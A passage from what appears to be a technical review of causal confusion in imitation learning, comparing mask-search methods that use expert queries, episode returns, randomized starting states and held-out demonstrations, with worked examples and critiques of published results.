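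A conference reviewer of de Haan and colleagues' submission disagreed, noting that the learned distribution earned clearly higher rewards in some of the plots. It does have an early advantage on MountainCar, but with only eight graphs the search soon catches up. A good starting point would help more with 30 or 50 features, where this method was hardest to train.

### What sharing one network costs

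With n features, uniform sampling gives every mask a weight of 2⁻ⁿ in the training loss. With three features, each mask gets an eighth of the training. With 30, a run of 600,000 examples has about a 0.06% chance of including the all-ones mask, so the network has to handle nearly every mask by generalizing from others.

How well this works probably depends on how unusual the mask is. With 30 features, about 96% of random masks show between 10 and 20 of them. If the expert uses only three, the correct mask shows just those three, and only about four random masks in a million show three features or fewer. The network gets some relevant training because an eighth of the masks include all three causes, but those masks almost always show a dozen or so other features too.

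Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, show how badly a policy can perform with a mask that was rare in training. They added random masks to ACT, a policy that predicts chunks of actions, and trained it to make a simulated two-armed robot pick up a red cube and pass it from one arm to the other. Six irrelevant cubes were on the table during training but not in the test. The mask had 153,600 bits, one for each number in the encoded image, and the search ran for 50 episodes. The success rates below are averages over three training runs, with 50 test episodes each.

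| Policy | Touched the cube | Completed the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ACT, no masks | 87% | 23% |
| Masked training, random mask | 91% | 48% |
| Masked training, mask from the search | 88% | 82% |
| Masked training, all-ones mask | 10% | 2% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the all-ones policy failed because it received too much irrelevant data and had too little training with everything visible. The second explanation is more convincing, because ordinary ACT also received the whole image and still touched the cube in 87% of episodes. Nearly all the training masks left about half of the 153,600 numbers visible, so a full image was unlike anything the masked network had trained on.

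The search found a mask that scores 82% and works much better than a random one. But 50 returns are too few to determine 153,600 separate weights, so the search did not establish which individual features the expert uses.

One remedy is to stop drawing masks uniformly. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, leave about half of their training batches unmasked. Doing the same here would make the all-ones mask a fairer comparison, including where de Haan and colleagues use it as their dropout baseline. However, it would not train the network any more on a mask with three ones out of 30.

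That requires training the network during the search, on the feature subsets the search is currently choosing. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) describes a classifier trained this way. Training on random subsets instead significantly reduced performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. De Haan and colleagues finish training the network before the search begins. Training a new policy on the selected features would fix the final policy, but the search would still have chosen those features by comparing policies that had little training on their own masks.

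## Choosing the graph by asking the expert

The network now contains a policy for every candidate graph, but we can't choose between them by how well they fit the demonstrations. In the earlier driving example, a policy that follows the brake light and one that follows the pedestrian agree on 90% of the recorded frames. They disagree when there is a pedestrian but the light is off, or when the light is on but there is no pedestrian. If the expert is still available, the learner can look for such states and ask the expert what to do in them.

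### From disagreement to a graph

De Haan and colleagues turn this idea into a search with five steps:

1. Draw a random mask at the start of each episode, run the policy for that mask, and record the states it visits.
2. Give each state a disagreement score, which is high when the policies for different masks would act differently there.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in the highest-scoring states.
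4. Draw a mask, measure its policy's error on the expert's answers, and refit the linear score to all the masks and errors so far. Repeat many times, drawing each new mask from the updated weights.
5. Return the mask that the final weights favor.

The score has to be the negative of the error. The published pseudocode instead fits the weights to the error and then favors masks with high scores, which would select the worst policy.

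Only step 3 uses the expert's time. The search can reuse the expert's answers to score any number of graphs, so only computing power limits how many it tries, as de Haan and colleagues noted in a 2018 workshop version.

The disagreement score of a state X is

D(X) = E_G[ KL( π_G(X) ‖ π_mix(X) ) ]

Here π_G(X) gives the probability of each action under the policy for mask G, π_mix(X) is the average of these probabilities over all masks, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose there are only two policies, and in some state one brakes with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The mixture then brakes with probability 0.5. The first policy's divergence from the mixture is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The second policy's divergence is the same, so the score is 0.37. If both policies brake with the same probability, whether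 0.9 or 0.5, so does the mixture, and the score is 0. Asking the expert about a state where all policies give the same action probabilities does not help, even if the action is uncertain, because no answer would favor one policy over another.

With the pedestrian and the light as the only features, there are four masks. The table gives each policy's probability of braking.

| State | Neither visible | Pedestrian only | Light only | Both visible | Disagreement (nats) |
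|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, light on | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Pedestrian, light off | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.39 |
| No pedestrian, light on | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.39 |
| No pedestrian, light off | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 |

The search would query the expert on the two middle rows. If it queries the second row and the expert brakes, the cross-entropy errors of the four policies, from left to right, are 0.69, 0, 2.30 and 0. Fitting the linear score to these errors gives weights of +1.50 for the pedestrian and −0.80 for the light, so the search keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. If it had queried the first row instead, the expert would also have braked, but the weights would have been +0.40 and +0.29, and the search would have kept both.

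Even the better question doesn't distinguish between the two policies that receive the pedestrian as an input, since both have zero error. The light gets a negative weight only because using it increases the error when the pedestrian is hidden from the policy. The recordings in this example also already contain some frames like the second row, with the expert's action, whereas queries are most useful when such frames are rare or missing.

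### What an answer is worth

The graph search needs far fewer expert answers than DAgger, because its policies are already trained and each answer only counts as evidence for or against them. DAgger uses the answers as training examples, and its network needs many of them to learn how to act in the states its policy reaches. Choosing one of MountainCar's eight graphs takes three bits of information, and an answer that names one of three actions supplies at most 1.58 bits, so two ideal answers could in principle be enough. Choosing one of Hopper's 16,384 graphs takes 14 bits. Real answers are less informative than ideal ones, so the search needs more of them than these minimums imply.

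The drawback is that the expert's answers don't improve any of the policies. If none of them learned to recover from a skid, no choice of mask will help, whereas DAgger could learn this from new labels.

The original DAgger experiments give an idea of how much labeling the expert has to do. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues collected about 1,000 steering labels per lap from a human expert. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell off after 15. At five labels per second, 15 laps take about 50 minutes of steering. For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It supplied 100,000 labels over 20 rounds, and the best policies covered about 3,000 of the 4,200 to 4,300 units of distance in an average stage.

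De Haan and colleagues describe an expert query as assigning a value to the state and observing the response, which is the operation do(X). But the expert actually labels complete states that the policies happened to reach. The brake light is off in some of them because the policy in control did not brake, not because someone switched it off. The learner changes who chooses the actions, so the light no longer depends on the expert's own decisions. In the workshop version, De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that setting a brake light directly may be impossible in practice, and propose interaction as an indirect substitute. Interaction can't produce a combination that no policy reaches, such as different speeds on the two dials.

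### Results on MountainCar and Hopper

De Haan and colleagues' search identified the correct graph within about 18 expert queries on MountainCar and 140 on Hopper. The resulting policies earned more reward than ordinary cloning with the previous action visible, and more than DAgger given the same number of queries. They earned less than a cloned policy that never saw the previous action. On Hopper, GAIL also outperformed them without querying the expert, but it needed 1,500 episodes of practice.

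DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to do well. The graph search needed roughly a tenth as many on MountainCar and a hundredth or less on Hopper. This comparison is somewhat unfair to DAgger, because the appendix counts the queries DAgger needed to match cloning without the previous action, and the graph search did not fully reach that level by asking the expert.

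The conditions also suited the search. The expert was a program, so fatigue or changes of mind did not affect its answers. In the MountainCar code that de Haan and colleagues released, the expert receives only the car's position and speed, so its answers could not depend on the previous action. Reviewers asked how many graphs the search scored, but the released code doesn't show this because it omits the expert-query search.

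### Why it failed on Atari

Expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues give no scores for them. The policies were probably not the problem, because choosing among them by episode return worked well on Pong and UpNDown. De Haan and colleagues believe that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. They write in the workshop version that two quite different policies may both be optimal.

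This could happen in Pong. Suppose the ball takes 60 frames to cross the screen. One policy moves the paddle later than the expert, disagrees on 20 frames, and still returns the ball. Another disagrees on only the last two frames but misses the ball and loses the point. The second policy looks much better when judged by agreement with the expert. This kind of error matters less in MountainCar, where a single wrong push only delays the car slightly.

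This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it against others. The Atari searches covered 30 or 50 features, compared with three and 14 in the other searches. The experts had also learned from their own play, so their answers may have been poor in the hopeless positions that a policy with a random mask gets into.

The disagreement score may also be part of the problem. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, one reviewer asked whether the wrong graphs might all agree. If seven policies brake with probability 0.1 and only the correct one brakes with probability 0.9, the score is 0.18 nats, about half the score for an even split. If the correct policy is one in a thousand, the score falls to 0.002, and the search would almost certainly query the expert about something else. A nuisance variable on its own should not cause this problem, since half of all random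 masks hide it. But if acting correctly requires several particular features to be visible and several others hidden, very few masks will qualify.

### Asking a person

A program can immediately give the right action for any state. A person standing in for the Hopper expert would have to specify three joint torques for a one-legged robot frozen in mid-hop, up to 140 times. Another reviewer doubted that real experts could answer out of context like this. Putting someone into a chosen state is difficult. The alternative is to show them the state and ask what they would do, which works only if the person and the learner have the same view of the state.

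People more often correct a robot by taking over while it is running. In the user study for *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method that blends the user's control with the robot's, 14 people with little or no experience of robot arms corrected a robot this way in a two-hour session. But people choose when to take over, and may never do so in the states where the candidate policies disagree most.

Asking the expert can be unsafe. De Haan and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy gets into. Showing the driver a video would avoid that risk, but a car would have to get into the situation first. The search finds situations to ask about by running policies with random masks, and in the driving example half of those policies can't see the pedestrian, so running them on a real road would be dangerous. A simulator avoids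 this danger, but it has to reproduce the misleading cue.

### Later methods and their query counts

Researchers have since used similar searches mainly to choose among classifiers. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains one network with two outputs that both fit the training labels. The training also pushes the two outputs toward statistical independence on unlabeled examples from the new setting. If every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand, one output may learn to recognize the animal and the other the background. The label for a picture of a cow in the desert then determines which output to keep.

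Lee and colleagues label 16 of the examples on which the outputs differ most, though a single label was sometimes enough. When the misleading cue matched the label perfectly in training, their method did better with four labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. The method is harder to apply to control because it needs unlabeled examples from the setting where the model will be used, and in control those examples depend on which policy is running.

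The counts rise only slightly with more candidates. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) looked for the best classifier in an existing pool on 26 tasks. They found one within 1% of the best accuracy with fewer than 25 labels more than half of the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. Earlier methods often needed several hundred to several thousand labels. After each answer, their method recalculates the probability that each model is the best and uses this to choose the next question. De Haan and colleagues instead select a whole set of states before asking any questions, which could waste questions on neighboring frames that all test the same thing. However, Kay and colleagues start from the consensus of the models, which would be a poor guide if most of the models relied on the same wrong cue.

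Choosing the questions carefully can reduce the number of labels needed. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies systems that combine a neural network with logical rules, and compares labeling random examples with always labeling the example that rules out the most wrong hypotheses. Random labeling increases the expected number of labels by a factor of roughly one divided by the share of examples on which the hypotheses disagree. In the recordings of the pedestrian example that share is 10%, so choosing frames at random would take about ten times as many labels. The estimate is empirical, and the careful strategy comes without a worst-case guarantee.

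*Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) proves that finding a near-best function in a plain list of k candidates takes a number of queries at most polynomial in k. But 30 features give a billion candidates, so this bound could still allow far too many queries. In such cases, the graph search can manage with few queries only if the linear score is roughly right.

Other recent methods ask people which of two complete runs they prefer. This is much easier than naming an action for a frozen state. The methods use the answers to infer how much weight each feature has in the person's reward function. In a user study of *CRED* (2026), participants answered six such questions per task. On a tabletop task with four features, the median correlation between the inferred reward and the true one was 0.97, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods.

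*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a way for a robot to ask about the features that a person's demonstrations left unclear. If someone teaches a robot to carry coffee and pays little attention to how close it passes to people, the robot shows the person two runs that differ in that distance and explains what to look for. In simulated tests with few queries, this targeting beat the standard method by up to 30.8%. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each significantly improved the robot's estimate of the person's reward function, and each strengthened the other's effect.

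Both methods start from a list of named features, such as the distance to a laptop, but a learner that sees only a game screen has no such list. Merker and colleagues also use a language model, instead of the person's answers, to judge which features are irrelevant to the task. Preferences can also differ from the behavior that imitation learning tries to copy, since the driver who slows down at the billboard out of habit might well prefer a run without the slowdown.

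## Choosing the graph by running policies and comparing returns

De Haan and colleagues offer a second way to choose a graph, which works even when the expert is no longer available. The learner runs each candidate policy and compares episode returns, the sums of reward over complete runs. A reward that penalizes hitting pedestrians, for example, would quickly expose the policy that follows the brake light. This method requires a task that produces a score and somewhere to run bad policies.

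### One episode for each mask

The search fits the same linear score as before, but each mask's score is now its return from one episode:

1. Draw a mask using the current weights.
2. Run the policy for that mask for one episode and add up the rewards.
3. Refit the linear score to all the masks and returns so far, and repeat from step 1.

The search outputs the most probable mask after a fixed number of episodes, which is 20 by default in the MountainCar code that de Haan and colleagues released. The code then runs the chosen mask for another 20 episodes to measure its average return.

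Each new score requires running an episode, unlike in the search with expert queries. This search also has no disagreement score to pick out informative states, so a run provides evidence about a feature only if it happens to reach states where that feature matters.

Taken literally, the exponential likelihood that de Haan and colleagues use makes the conclusion depend on the units of the reward. A return of −120 on MountainCar would make a graph about 485 million times as likely as a return of −140, even though the difference could easily be due to luck. Setting the temperature τ to 10 reduces the ratio to about 7. But the right temperature depends on the size of the returns, and 10 would be very high for a task whose returns range from 0 to 10.

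### When a linear score goes wrong

A linear score can mislead the search for longer than it did with the pedestrian and the light. Suppose a task has two features, a cause C and a nuisance variable N. A policy that sees only N does fairly well, and a policy that sees both relies too heavily on N. The hypothetical returns are:

| | N hidden | N visible |
|---|---|---|
| C hidden | 0 | 6 |
| C visible | 10 | 5 |

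The best mask shows C alone. If the search tries all four masks equally often, showing C raises the average return from 3 to 7.5, and showing N raises it from 5 to 5.5. The fitted weights are therefore +4.5 for C and +0.5 for N. Since both are positive, the search would keep both features and end with a return of 5, which is worse than using either feature alone. The fitted score predicts 7.75 for both features and 7.25 for C alone, but the real returns are 5 and 10.

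The trouble is that N adds 6 to the return when C is hidden and subtracts 5 when C is visible, but a linear score has only one number for the effect of N. If C is visible in a share p of the trials, and N appears equally often with and without it, that number is

weight of N = 6(1 − p) − 5p = 6 − 11p

This is +0.5 when p is one half. It turns negative once C is visible in more than about 55% of trials, and it approaches −5 as p approaches 1. The search itself raises p, because with τ = 1 a weight of +4.5 makes C visible in 99% of new masks. If the search has tried each mask once, one more episode with C visible lowers the weight of N to −0.29, whether or not N is visible in that episode, and the search then drops N.

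But the search doesn't always recover. The same calculation gives C a weight of 10 − 11q, where q is the share of trials with N visible, so C looks harmful if N is visible in more than 91% of them. Suppose the first two masks are the empty one and N alone, in either order, which has a one-in-eight chance. N then has a weight of +6 and C a weight of 0. Almost every later mask will include N, and the first one that also includes C returns 5, which gives C a weight of −1. The score then fits every return so far exactly. With τ = 1, the mask showing C alone will come up only about once in 1,500 episodes, so the search will probably settle on N alone and a return of 6. This could not happen in the earlier example with the pedestrian and the light, because showing the pedestrian always raised the return there.

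The code that de Haan and colleagues released partly protects against this by fitting the weights with ridge regression, which adds a penalty that pulls them toward zero. The penalty has the most effect when there are few episodes. After the same unlucky start, it would reduce the weight of N from 6 to 2 and raise the chance that the next mask shows C alone from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 17.

### Noisy returns

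Raising the temperature also makes the search less likely to get stuck, but more sensitive to noise. With τ = 10 in this example, the search would keep trying all four masks fairly often. In the long run, C would be visible about 62% of the time, and the weight of N would settle near −0.8 instead of −5. The search would still drop N because its weight is negative, but noise could easily hide such a small effect.

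Two episodes with the same mask can have very different returns, for example because the car starts in a different place. If the returns have a standard deviation of s and a feature is visible in about half of n episodes, the standard error of its weight is roughly 2s/√n. With s = 4, a weight of −5 is two standard errors below zero after about 10 episodes, but a weight of −0.8 takes about 400. So it helps to find the important causes early and then test the other features with those causes visible.

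De Haan and colleagues point out that noisy returns make scoring every graph separately even less practical. With the linear score, one lucky run with a bad mask has less influence than it would if the search kept the mask with the best run.

In their 2018 workshop version, de Haan and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of running the graphs one after another and keeping the one with the highest average return. On MountainCar, this took about four runs on average when the order was random. On Hopper, only the search with the linear score succeeded. They had also ranked Hopper's graphs by how probable each seemed from the demonstrations, and the correct graph came 743rd out of 16,384, so working down that list would have taken 743 episodes to try it once.

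### Results on MountainCar and Hopper

On both tasks, the search took only tens of episodes to close most of the gap between cloning with the previous action visible and cloning with noise in its place. De Haan and colleagues found that the final masks kept the true causes and left out the previous action.

The Hopper result is the more impressive of the two. Hopper's 14 features are 11 measurements of the robot's state and three numbers for the previous action, so a random mask hides all three nuisance variables only one time in eight. De Haan and colleagues plot the search over 100 episodes, enough to try at most 0.6% of the possible masks. The scores of most masks must have been estimated from those of others, so the linear score was evidently a good enough approximation on this task.

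Choosing by return also led to better final policies than choosing by the expert's answers, though the difference can be small. In one comparison on MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues report a reward of −137 after 30 episodes and −140 after 20 expert queries, without giving a spread for either.

GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper to match the graph search. GAIL does not use the reward, but has to learn a whole policy during those episodes. De Haan and colleagues did not run GAIL on MountainCar because standard implementations can't handle discrete actions.

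GAIL did not seem to suffer from causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues trained it on Hopper for 5,000 episodes with and without the previous action visible, and the two learning curves did not differ significantly. A reviewer of their submission suggested that this is because a policy that relies on the wrong cause visits different states from the expert, which GAIL's second network can detect. For example, a policy that follows the brake light often faces a pedestrian without braking, a combination that never occurs in the recordings.

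### Results on Atari

The Atari searches were much longer. The first public version of the paper, from May 2019, gives scores after 1,000 episodes, a number de Haan and colleagues chose in advance. All the policies in this table used the image encoder's features, which numbered 30 for every game in this version.

| Policy | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, previous action not shown | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
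| Cloning, previous action shown | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Mask from the search, previous action shown | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |
| All-ones mask, previous action shown | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |

The search closed 96% of the gap on Pong and about half of it on Enduro. On UpNDown it did better than cloning without the planted cue, which was supposed to be the upper limit, possibly because the ordinary UpNDown screen contains misleading features of its own and a search that selects for score can remove those too. But the table lists the search's best models without spreads, so the extra 12 points may be luck. The scores for Enduro and UpNDown are far lower than those of Park and colleagues on the same games, probably because the reward scales differ, so they can only be compared with each other.

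The published version replaces this table with learning curves that run to 2,000 episodes per game. De Haan and colleagues report there that the search matched cloning without the cue on Pong and UpNDown, and significantly outperformed cloning with the cue on all three games. GAIL did no better than chance on any of them. Running the policies seems essential to the method's success here, since Park and colleagues later found that a version without any interaction was weak in most Atari games.

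Nobody has a list of the true causes among 30 features taken from an image, so the mask can't be checked against one. De Haan and colleagues instead visualized the Pong mask. They encoded a frame, replaced the features the search rejected with random values, and decoded the result back into an image. The ball and paddles stayed the same, while the digit showing the previous action changed or became unreadable. When they used a random mask that rejected the same number of features, the ball and paddles changed as well. This is good evidence that the search kept the important parts of the scene, but it comes from a few example images from one game and doesn't show that every feature the search kept was necessary.

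### Why not use reinforcement learning?

A learner that can run policies and observe rewards could ignore the demonstrations and learn the task by reinforcement learning, as the experts did. De Haan and colleagues reply that their search needs only the total reward for each completed run, not a reward at every time step. This could make it useful for a robot whose owner is willing to say whether each attempt succeeded but not to grade every movement.

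They also emphasize that the search needs few episodes, because it only has to learn which mask to use. On MountainCar that means learning three weights and a constant, while the demonstrations have already determined the policy network's parameters, of which there are about 5,600. The drawback is that the search can never do better than the best policy already in the network, while reinforcement learning can keep improving and may overtake the expert.

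This reply is convincing for MountainCar and Hopper, but less so for Atari. A game of Pong lasts until one side has 21 points, so 1,000 episodes contain at least 21,000 points. A reinforcement learning algorithm could learn a lot from that much play, especially if it started from a cloned policy. De Haan and colleagues compare the search with GAIL and dropout but not with this alternative, so we can't tell from their results how much interaction the search saves on Atari.

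### What the return rewards

Searching by return finds the inputs that help the policy earn reward, while searching by the expert's answers finds the inputs the expert responds to. These can differ when the expert acts out of habit, as with the driver who slows down at the billboard, or when the learner sees less than the expert. For example, if the learner has a poor view of the road, a second camera that the expert never used could help it work out when to brake. A search by return would rightly keep that camera.

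The search can't find every useful input, however, because all the candidate policies learned to predict the expert's actions. If the driver ignores the lane-departure warning, the network is unlikely to learn to steer in response to it. Making the warning visible would then hardly change the return.

Inputs that make no difference to the return are a problem if the aim is to identify causes. Their true weights are zero, so noise determines the sign of their fitted weights, and the search will keep about half of them. The search can reliably reject a nuisance variable only if that variable measurably lowers the return. The previous action does so on MountainCar and Hopper, which helps to explain why the search recovered the correct graph there. The search can also miss rare causes. If the oil lamp comes on in one episode out of ten, it will probably come on only about twice in a search of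 20 episodes, and it may be hidden from the policy both times.

Comparing returns can also be riskier than asking the expert. Another reviewer of de Haan and colleagues' paper asked whether it is safe to run a learner's policy in the real world to collect rewards. With expert queries, a safety driver could stop the car as soon as it reached an informative state, and the expert could label that state later. Measuring the return requires letting the run finish.

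De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their remedy only in synthetic settings, where they had added the misleading cue. They did not try the search on a driving policy. Chen and colleagues later developed a robot version that also selects the mask by episode reward, but they have so far run it only in simulation.

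## Finding irrelevant features from varied starting states and recorded data

Pfrommer and colleagues control the starting state of each demonstration, then look for irrelevant features in the recordings, without querying the expert or comparing returns. They hide the features they find and train a policy on the rest with ordinary behavior cloning.

### Randomizing the starting state

The method separates the state of the system, such as a cart's position and speed, from the features the learner observes, which an encoder extracts from the image. An experimenter sets the state at random before each demonstration and lets the expert act. The method keeps a feature if at least one state variable meets both of these conditions:

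1. Across the demonstrations, the variable's starting value is statistically dependent on the feature's starting value.
2. The variable's starting value is also dependent on one of the expert's actions in the first H time steps, a period called the reaction horizon.

If no state variable meets both conditions, the method masks the feature for the whole run, because a real cause should lie on a path from the state, through the feature, to the action.

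In the earlier example of the pedestrian and the brake light, a coin flip decides whether each recording starts with a pedestrian in the road, and the light's first value is random because there is no previous action for it to show. The method keeps the pedestrian feature because the pedestrian's presence determines both what the learner sees and whether the expert brakes. Since the pedestrian's presence is unrelated to the light's first value, the method masks the light.

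One time step later, this would no longer work. The light now shows the expert's first action, and the pedestrian has probably not arrived or left since. The light is therefore on in 90% of the recordings that have a pedestrian in the second step, so the method would keep the light. From the second step on, almost all variables share earlier causes. At the first step, the only possible common cause is whatever produced the starting conditions, and setting the state at random removes that cause's influence on the state.

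### Measuring dependence

Pfrommer and colleagues test for dependence with Hoeffding's D, which compares how often two variables are both below given values with how often that would happen if they were independent. It can detect curved relationships that a correlation coefficient misses. D ranges from −0.5 to 1, and a value above zero indicates dependence. Each demonstration supplies only one pair of values per test, such as the cart's starting position and the expert's third action. A test on 1,000 pairs takes milliseconds.

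The threshold on CartPole, one of the two test tasks, is 0.001 instead of zero because an encoder never separates the features perfectly. For two normally distributed variables, a D of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. The method would mask a cause with a weaker link, however many demonstrations it had. But a much lower threshold would keep some nuisance variables by chance, since with 1,000 demonstrations the D of two unrelated variables has a standard deviation of about 0.0005.

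A feature can meet both conditions without being a cause, because the state may affect the action by another route. The method would keep both speed dials from the earlier example, because the car's speed determines both readings and affects the driver's actions. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore call the features they keep "potential causes".

### What the theorems guarantee

By Theorem 1, as the number of demonstrations grows without limit, the method will almost surely not mask a feature that influences the expert's actions. The starting distribution must give every possible state positive probability density. If every demonstration started in the same state, each feature's starting value would be constant and therefore independent of everything, so the method would mask every feature.

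The difficult part of the proof is that setting the state from outside could hide a real dependence. For example, a higher starting value might raise a feature under some unobserved initial conditions and lower it under others, so that the effects cancel on average. The proof represents these conditions as a random number drawn uniformly between a and b. If the effects cancel exactly for one value of b, then moving b slightly adds or removes cases that do have an effect, so they no longer cancel. Exact cancellation therefore occurs only for a set of ranges with measure zero.

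Theorem 2 states that randomizing the starting states does not stop the method from masking a nuisance variable that it would otherwise mask correctly. Setting the state only removes arrows from the causal graph, so it can't create a new dependence.

Proposition 3 describes a case where randomizing makes the mask strictly better. Suppose the recordings start mid-drive, when the light already shows the driver's reaction to a pedestrian who may still be there. The unrecorded past links the light to the pedestrian, so the method would keep the light. If the experimenter instead places the pedestrian at random, the link disappears and the method masks the light.

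### How realistic are the assumptions?

One of the theorems' four assumptions is that the causal graph stays the same at every time step. The method needs this because it uses the start of a run to draw conclusions about the whole run. But a robot's operator may look at the bin only once the gripper holds a can. The method can detect this only if some demonstrations start with the can already in the gripper, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but slow on a real robot.

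The method also assumes that the expert uses only information derived from the state. How restrictive this is depends on which variables the state includes. In Reacher, the other test task, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, and Pfrommer and colleagues include the target's position in the state. If they had left it out, the method would probably have masked the target. The method therefore requires someone to list the state variables and record their starting values, though not to supply a causal graph.

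The expert must also react to a feature within H steps. On CartPole, H is 3 out of 100 time steps, or 0.15 seconds, which is long enough for a computer controller to react but too short for a human driver. The theorems still hold if H covers the whole run, but a larger H takes more computation. It also gives state variables more time to affect the actions indirectly, so the method may keep more features than it should.

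The last assumption, a continuity condition, is that variables have smooth probability distributions and that small changes in one don't cause jumps in the distributions of the others. This excludes on-or-off variables such as the pedestrian and the brake light, so the theorems don't cover that example, although the method works there. Taken literally, the condition also excludes deterministic physics, even though the same paper defines the next state as a deterministic function of the current state and action. Pfrommer and colleagues treat the condition as technical and mention versions of Hoeffding's test that don't need continuous distributions.

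The theorems also assume faithfulness, which matters in practice because the method compares one state variable with one action at a time. It would therefore mask both headlight switches from the earlier example, even though they are the only variables the expert uses.

### CartPole and Reacher

In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. Pfrommer and colleagues added a colored square to the corner of the image, with the color showing the previous push. In Reacher, the position of a red dot in the corner shows the last two joint torques. Both cues take random values at the first step, so they are independent of the starting state by design.

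On both tasks, the masked policy did much better than ordinary cloning over five runs. On CartPole, it came close to a policy trained with the corner of the image covered by hand. The encoder had produced three features, and the method masked only the one that captured the square's color. On Reacher, a gap remained between automatic and manual masking. Pfrommer and colleagues think this is probably because the encoder did not fully separate the dot from the rest of the scene. They argue that masking removes a cue completely, whereas randomly dropping objects in training only weakens the policy's reliance on it.

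The method needs no expert queries, but it needs 1,000 demonstrations for CartPole and 2,000 for Reacher, each from its own random start. A computer controller can supply these easily, but a person would probably find it less work to answer 18 or even 140 well-chosen queries.

### Held-out demonstrations from somewhere else

Researchers who can't set the starting state may still be able to record the expert in a second environment. Ordinary held-out demonstrations contain the same misleading cue as the training data, but *Masked Imitation Learning* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses ones in which the cue behaves differently.

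Their mask has one bit for each input, such as a camera view or the gripper's velocity, and starts with every bit set to one. For each bit in turn, they train one policy with the input visible and another with it hidden, then keep whichever setting gives the lower error on the held-out demonstrations. They cycle through the inputs until the error stops improving.

In the real-robot task, an arm must go to the section of a bookshelf behind an orange standing book. A side camera shows the standing books, and an overhead camera shows the stacks behind them. The orange book always stood in front of the blue stack in the training data, but not in the held-out demonstrations. The method hid the overhead view. The other two tasks, putting a can in a bin and fitting a square nut over a pole, are simulated.

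| Task | Success with all inputs | With the learned mask | With a mask chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 22.7% ± 29.5 | 56.0% ± 5.3 | 56.0% ± 5.3 |
| Square nut | 12.7% ± 5.2 | 56.7% ± 9.8 | 59.3% ± 8.2 |
| Bookshelf | 54.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

The held-out set can be small. On a version of Reacher with a different layout of targets, 100 training demonstrations and 10 held-out ones were enough to match the hand-picked mask. Training is the larger burden. Each pass trains two policies per input, which comes to 12 for the square-nut task's six inputs and would come to 60 for 30 features.

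Hao and colleagues also tried an approach that takes less computation on the square-nut task. They trained one network with random masks, much like the graph-parameterized policy but without the mask as an input, and scored all 64 masks on the held-out demonstrations. In each of three runs, the mask with the lowest error had a success rate of 0%. This suggests that prediction error can be an unreliable way to choose masks when they all share one network.

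The method also keeps harmless redundant inputs, and its result can depend on the order in which it tries the bits. More fundamentally, the second environment has to change how the irrelevant input correlates with the expert's actions. Recording the same driver in another town would not help much with the brake light if pedestrians there appeared and left at the same rate, because the light would predict braking just as well.

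### Choosing which recorded moments to train on

Sometimes only one fixed set of recordings is available. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) works entirely from recordings but addresses a different problem, in which measurement errors corrupt the states that the expert acted on. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) keeps every feature but changes how often training uses each recorded moment.

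Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded transitions without any further interaction. A transition consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state, so the recordings must include rewards, which cloning does not need. Gupta and colleagues train several networks to predict the total future reward of each action, with a penalty that discourages high predictions for actions missing from the data. Training normally draws all transitions equally often, and therefore rarely uses the ones that contradict a misleading cue. They instead favor transitions in one of two ways:

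- **By uncertainty:** they favor transitions where the networks disagree about an action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average action in that state.
- **By loss:** they favor transitions with a large temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the predicted value and the reward received plus the value predicted for the next state.

In the Traffic-World task, a car on a grid follows other vehicles to a traffic light. A tile in the corner turns yellow when the vehicle ahead is stopped, and obeying the tile is right in 98% of the data. With uniform sampling, the policy that could see the tile needed four times as many training steps as one that couldn't. Sampling by uncertainty removed nearly all of this delay. Sampling by loss sometimes worked very early but varied widely between runs. After one pass through the data, transitions in which the recorded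 car moved forward despite the yellow tile ranked in about the top 2% for uncertainty. This is good evidence that sampling by uncertainty finds the right exceptions without labels.

In a maze task, the goal was in the top-right corner in 6,000 recorded episodes and at a random location in another 200. Both kinds of active sampling matched the best result of uniform sampling in half as many steps, but all three methods reached similar final rewards. Uniform sampling also provided enough information to learn the right goal, but learning took longer.

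The gain was larger on the Atari racing game Enduro with the previous action printed on the screen, where active sampling earned about 40% more reward. Active sampling with 70% of the data also beat uniform sampling with all of the data. But Gupta and colleagues chose Enduro because it showed a clear problem, and the printed action caused confusion in only a few of the 20 Atari games they tried. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the printed action had not harmed cloning on Enduro at all, so its effect seems to depend on the learning method as well as the game.

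### What re-weighting cannot do

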